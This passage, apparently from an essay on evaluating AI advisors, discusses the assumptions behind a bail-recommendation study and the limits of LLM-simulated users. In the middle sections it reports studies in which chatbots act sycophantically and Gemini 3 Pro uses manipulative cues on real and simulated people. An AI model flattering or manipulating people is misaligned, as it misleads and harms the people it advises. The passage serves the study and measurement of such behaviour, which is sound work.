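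The method needs several assumptions besides random assignment. One is that the recommendation affects what defendants do only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. If the judge tells a defendant that the formula rated him as high-risk, the defendant may behave differently, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. The judge could also order monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If recommendations led the judge to order more monitoring, a signature bond would mean something different in each group, and the unknown number would no longer cancel out.

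A recommendation in one case must not affect the judge's decisions in other cases either. A judge who sees the formula's advice in half of all cases might learn how the formula works and apply that knowledge to the rest, which would hide some of the advice's effect. To reduce this concern, the researchers analysed only first arrests.

The definition of a mistake is also narrow, because it depends only on what would happen with a signature bond. If someone would miss his court date whatever the judge decided, the method counts cash bail as correct even though it made no difference to whether he appeared.

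Many chatbots would break the first assumption. A medical chatbot may tell a patient to stay home and explain how to look after herself there. Staying home would then be safer for people with the chatbot than for people without it, so researchers couldn't use the subtraction to count mistaken decisions. They could still compare the two groups' health.

### Simulated people

Researchers could avoid the ethical limits by having a language model play the person who receives the advice. This harms nobody and lets them run thousands of conversations cheaply. But simulated people behave differently from real ones, sometimes in ways that matter a great deal for persuasion.

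*PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people with simulated users in conversations with personalised models. The models were more sycophantic than the real people but less sycophantic than the simulated users, who started agreeing and flattering almost immediately. Real users and models also tended to become more sycophantic together, whereas models became less sycophantic as simulated users became more so. A simulation could therefore miss a harmful spiral in which a person and a chatbot keep encouraging each other.

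Such differences are easy to overlook because the conversations look similar. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated and real users took about the same number of turns and wrote about as much per turn. But simulated users included words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, versus 19.9% for real users, and asked questions about twice as often. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the gaps in the results.

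Simulated people may also be too alike. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), simulated participants had more extreme and more consistent preferences than real ones. Researchers who use simulations to plan an experiment could therefore recruit too few people. If the standard deviation of ratings is half as large among simulated users as among real people, a study planned from the simulated ratings will recruit only a quarter of the participants it needs.

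In the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones. Different instructions may explain this, because the researchers note that they could prompt the model to act more adversarially in simulations than was acceptable with real participants. To find the cause, researchers would have to use identical instructions with both groups. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics had a fairly similar relative effect in both settings, making cues about 2.9 times as common with simulated people and 3.4 times as common with real ones.

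A simulation can be useful for comparing two advisors even if its overall rates are wrong. Suppose simulated people choose badly 60% of the time with a directed advisor and 40% with a neutral one, while the figures for real people are 35% and 15%. The simulation overstates both rates but gets the 20-point effect right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites Li and Ji, who argue for judging simulations by such effects, and a study by Kirk and colleagues that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins. Other work it reviews found that simulated users are too cooperative and understate differences between groups.

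Some of the evidence on manipulation is also encouraging. *SusBench* found that AI agents were about as sensitive to manipulative web designs as people were. It suggests using agents for a first round of tests, followed by more cautious experiments with people, because agents don't get tired or emotional. Simulations are well suited to finding advisors that are too dangerous to test on anyone. They are much less suited to showing that an advisor is safe, since a simulated patient may resist bad advice just by knowing more medicine than a real patient, as the simulated patients in the Oxford study apparently did.
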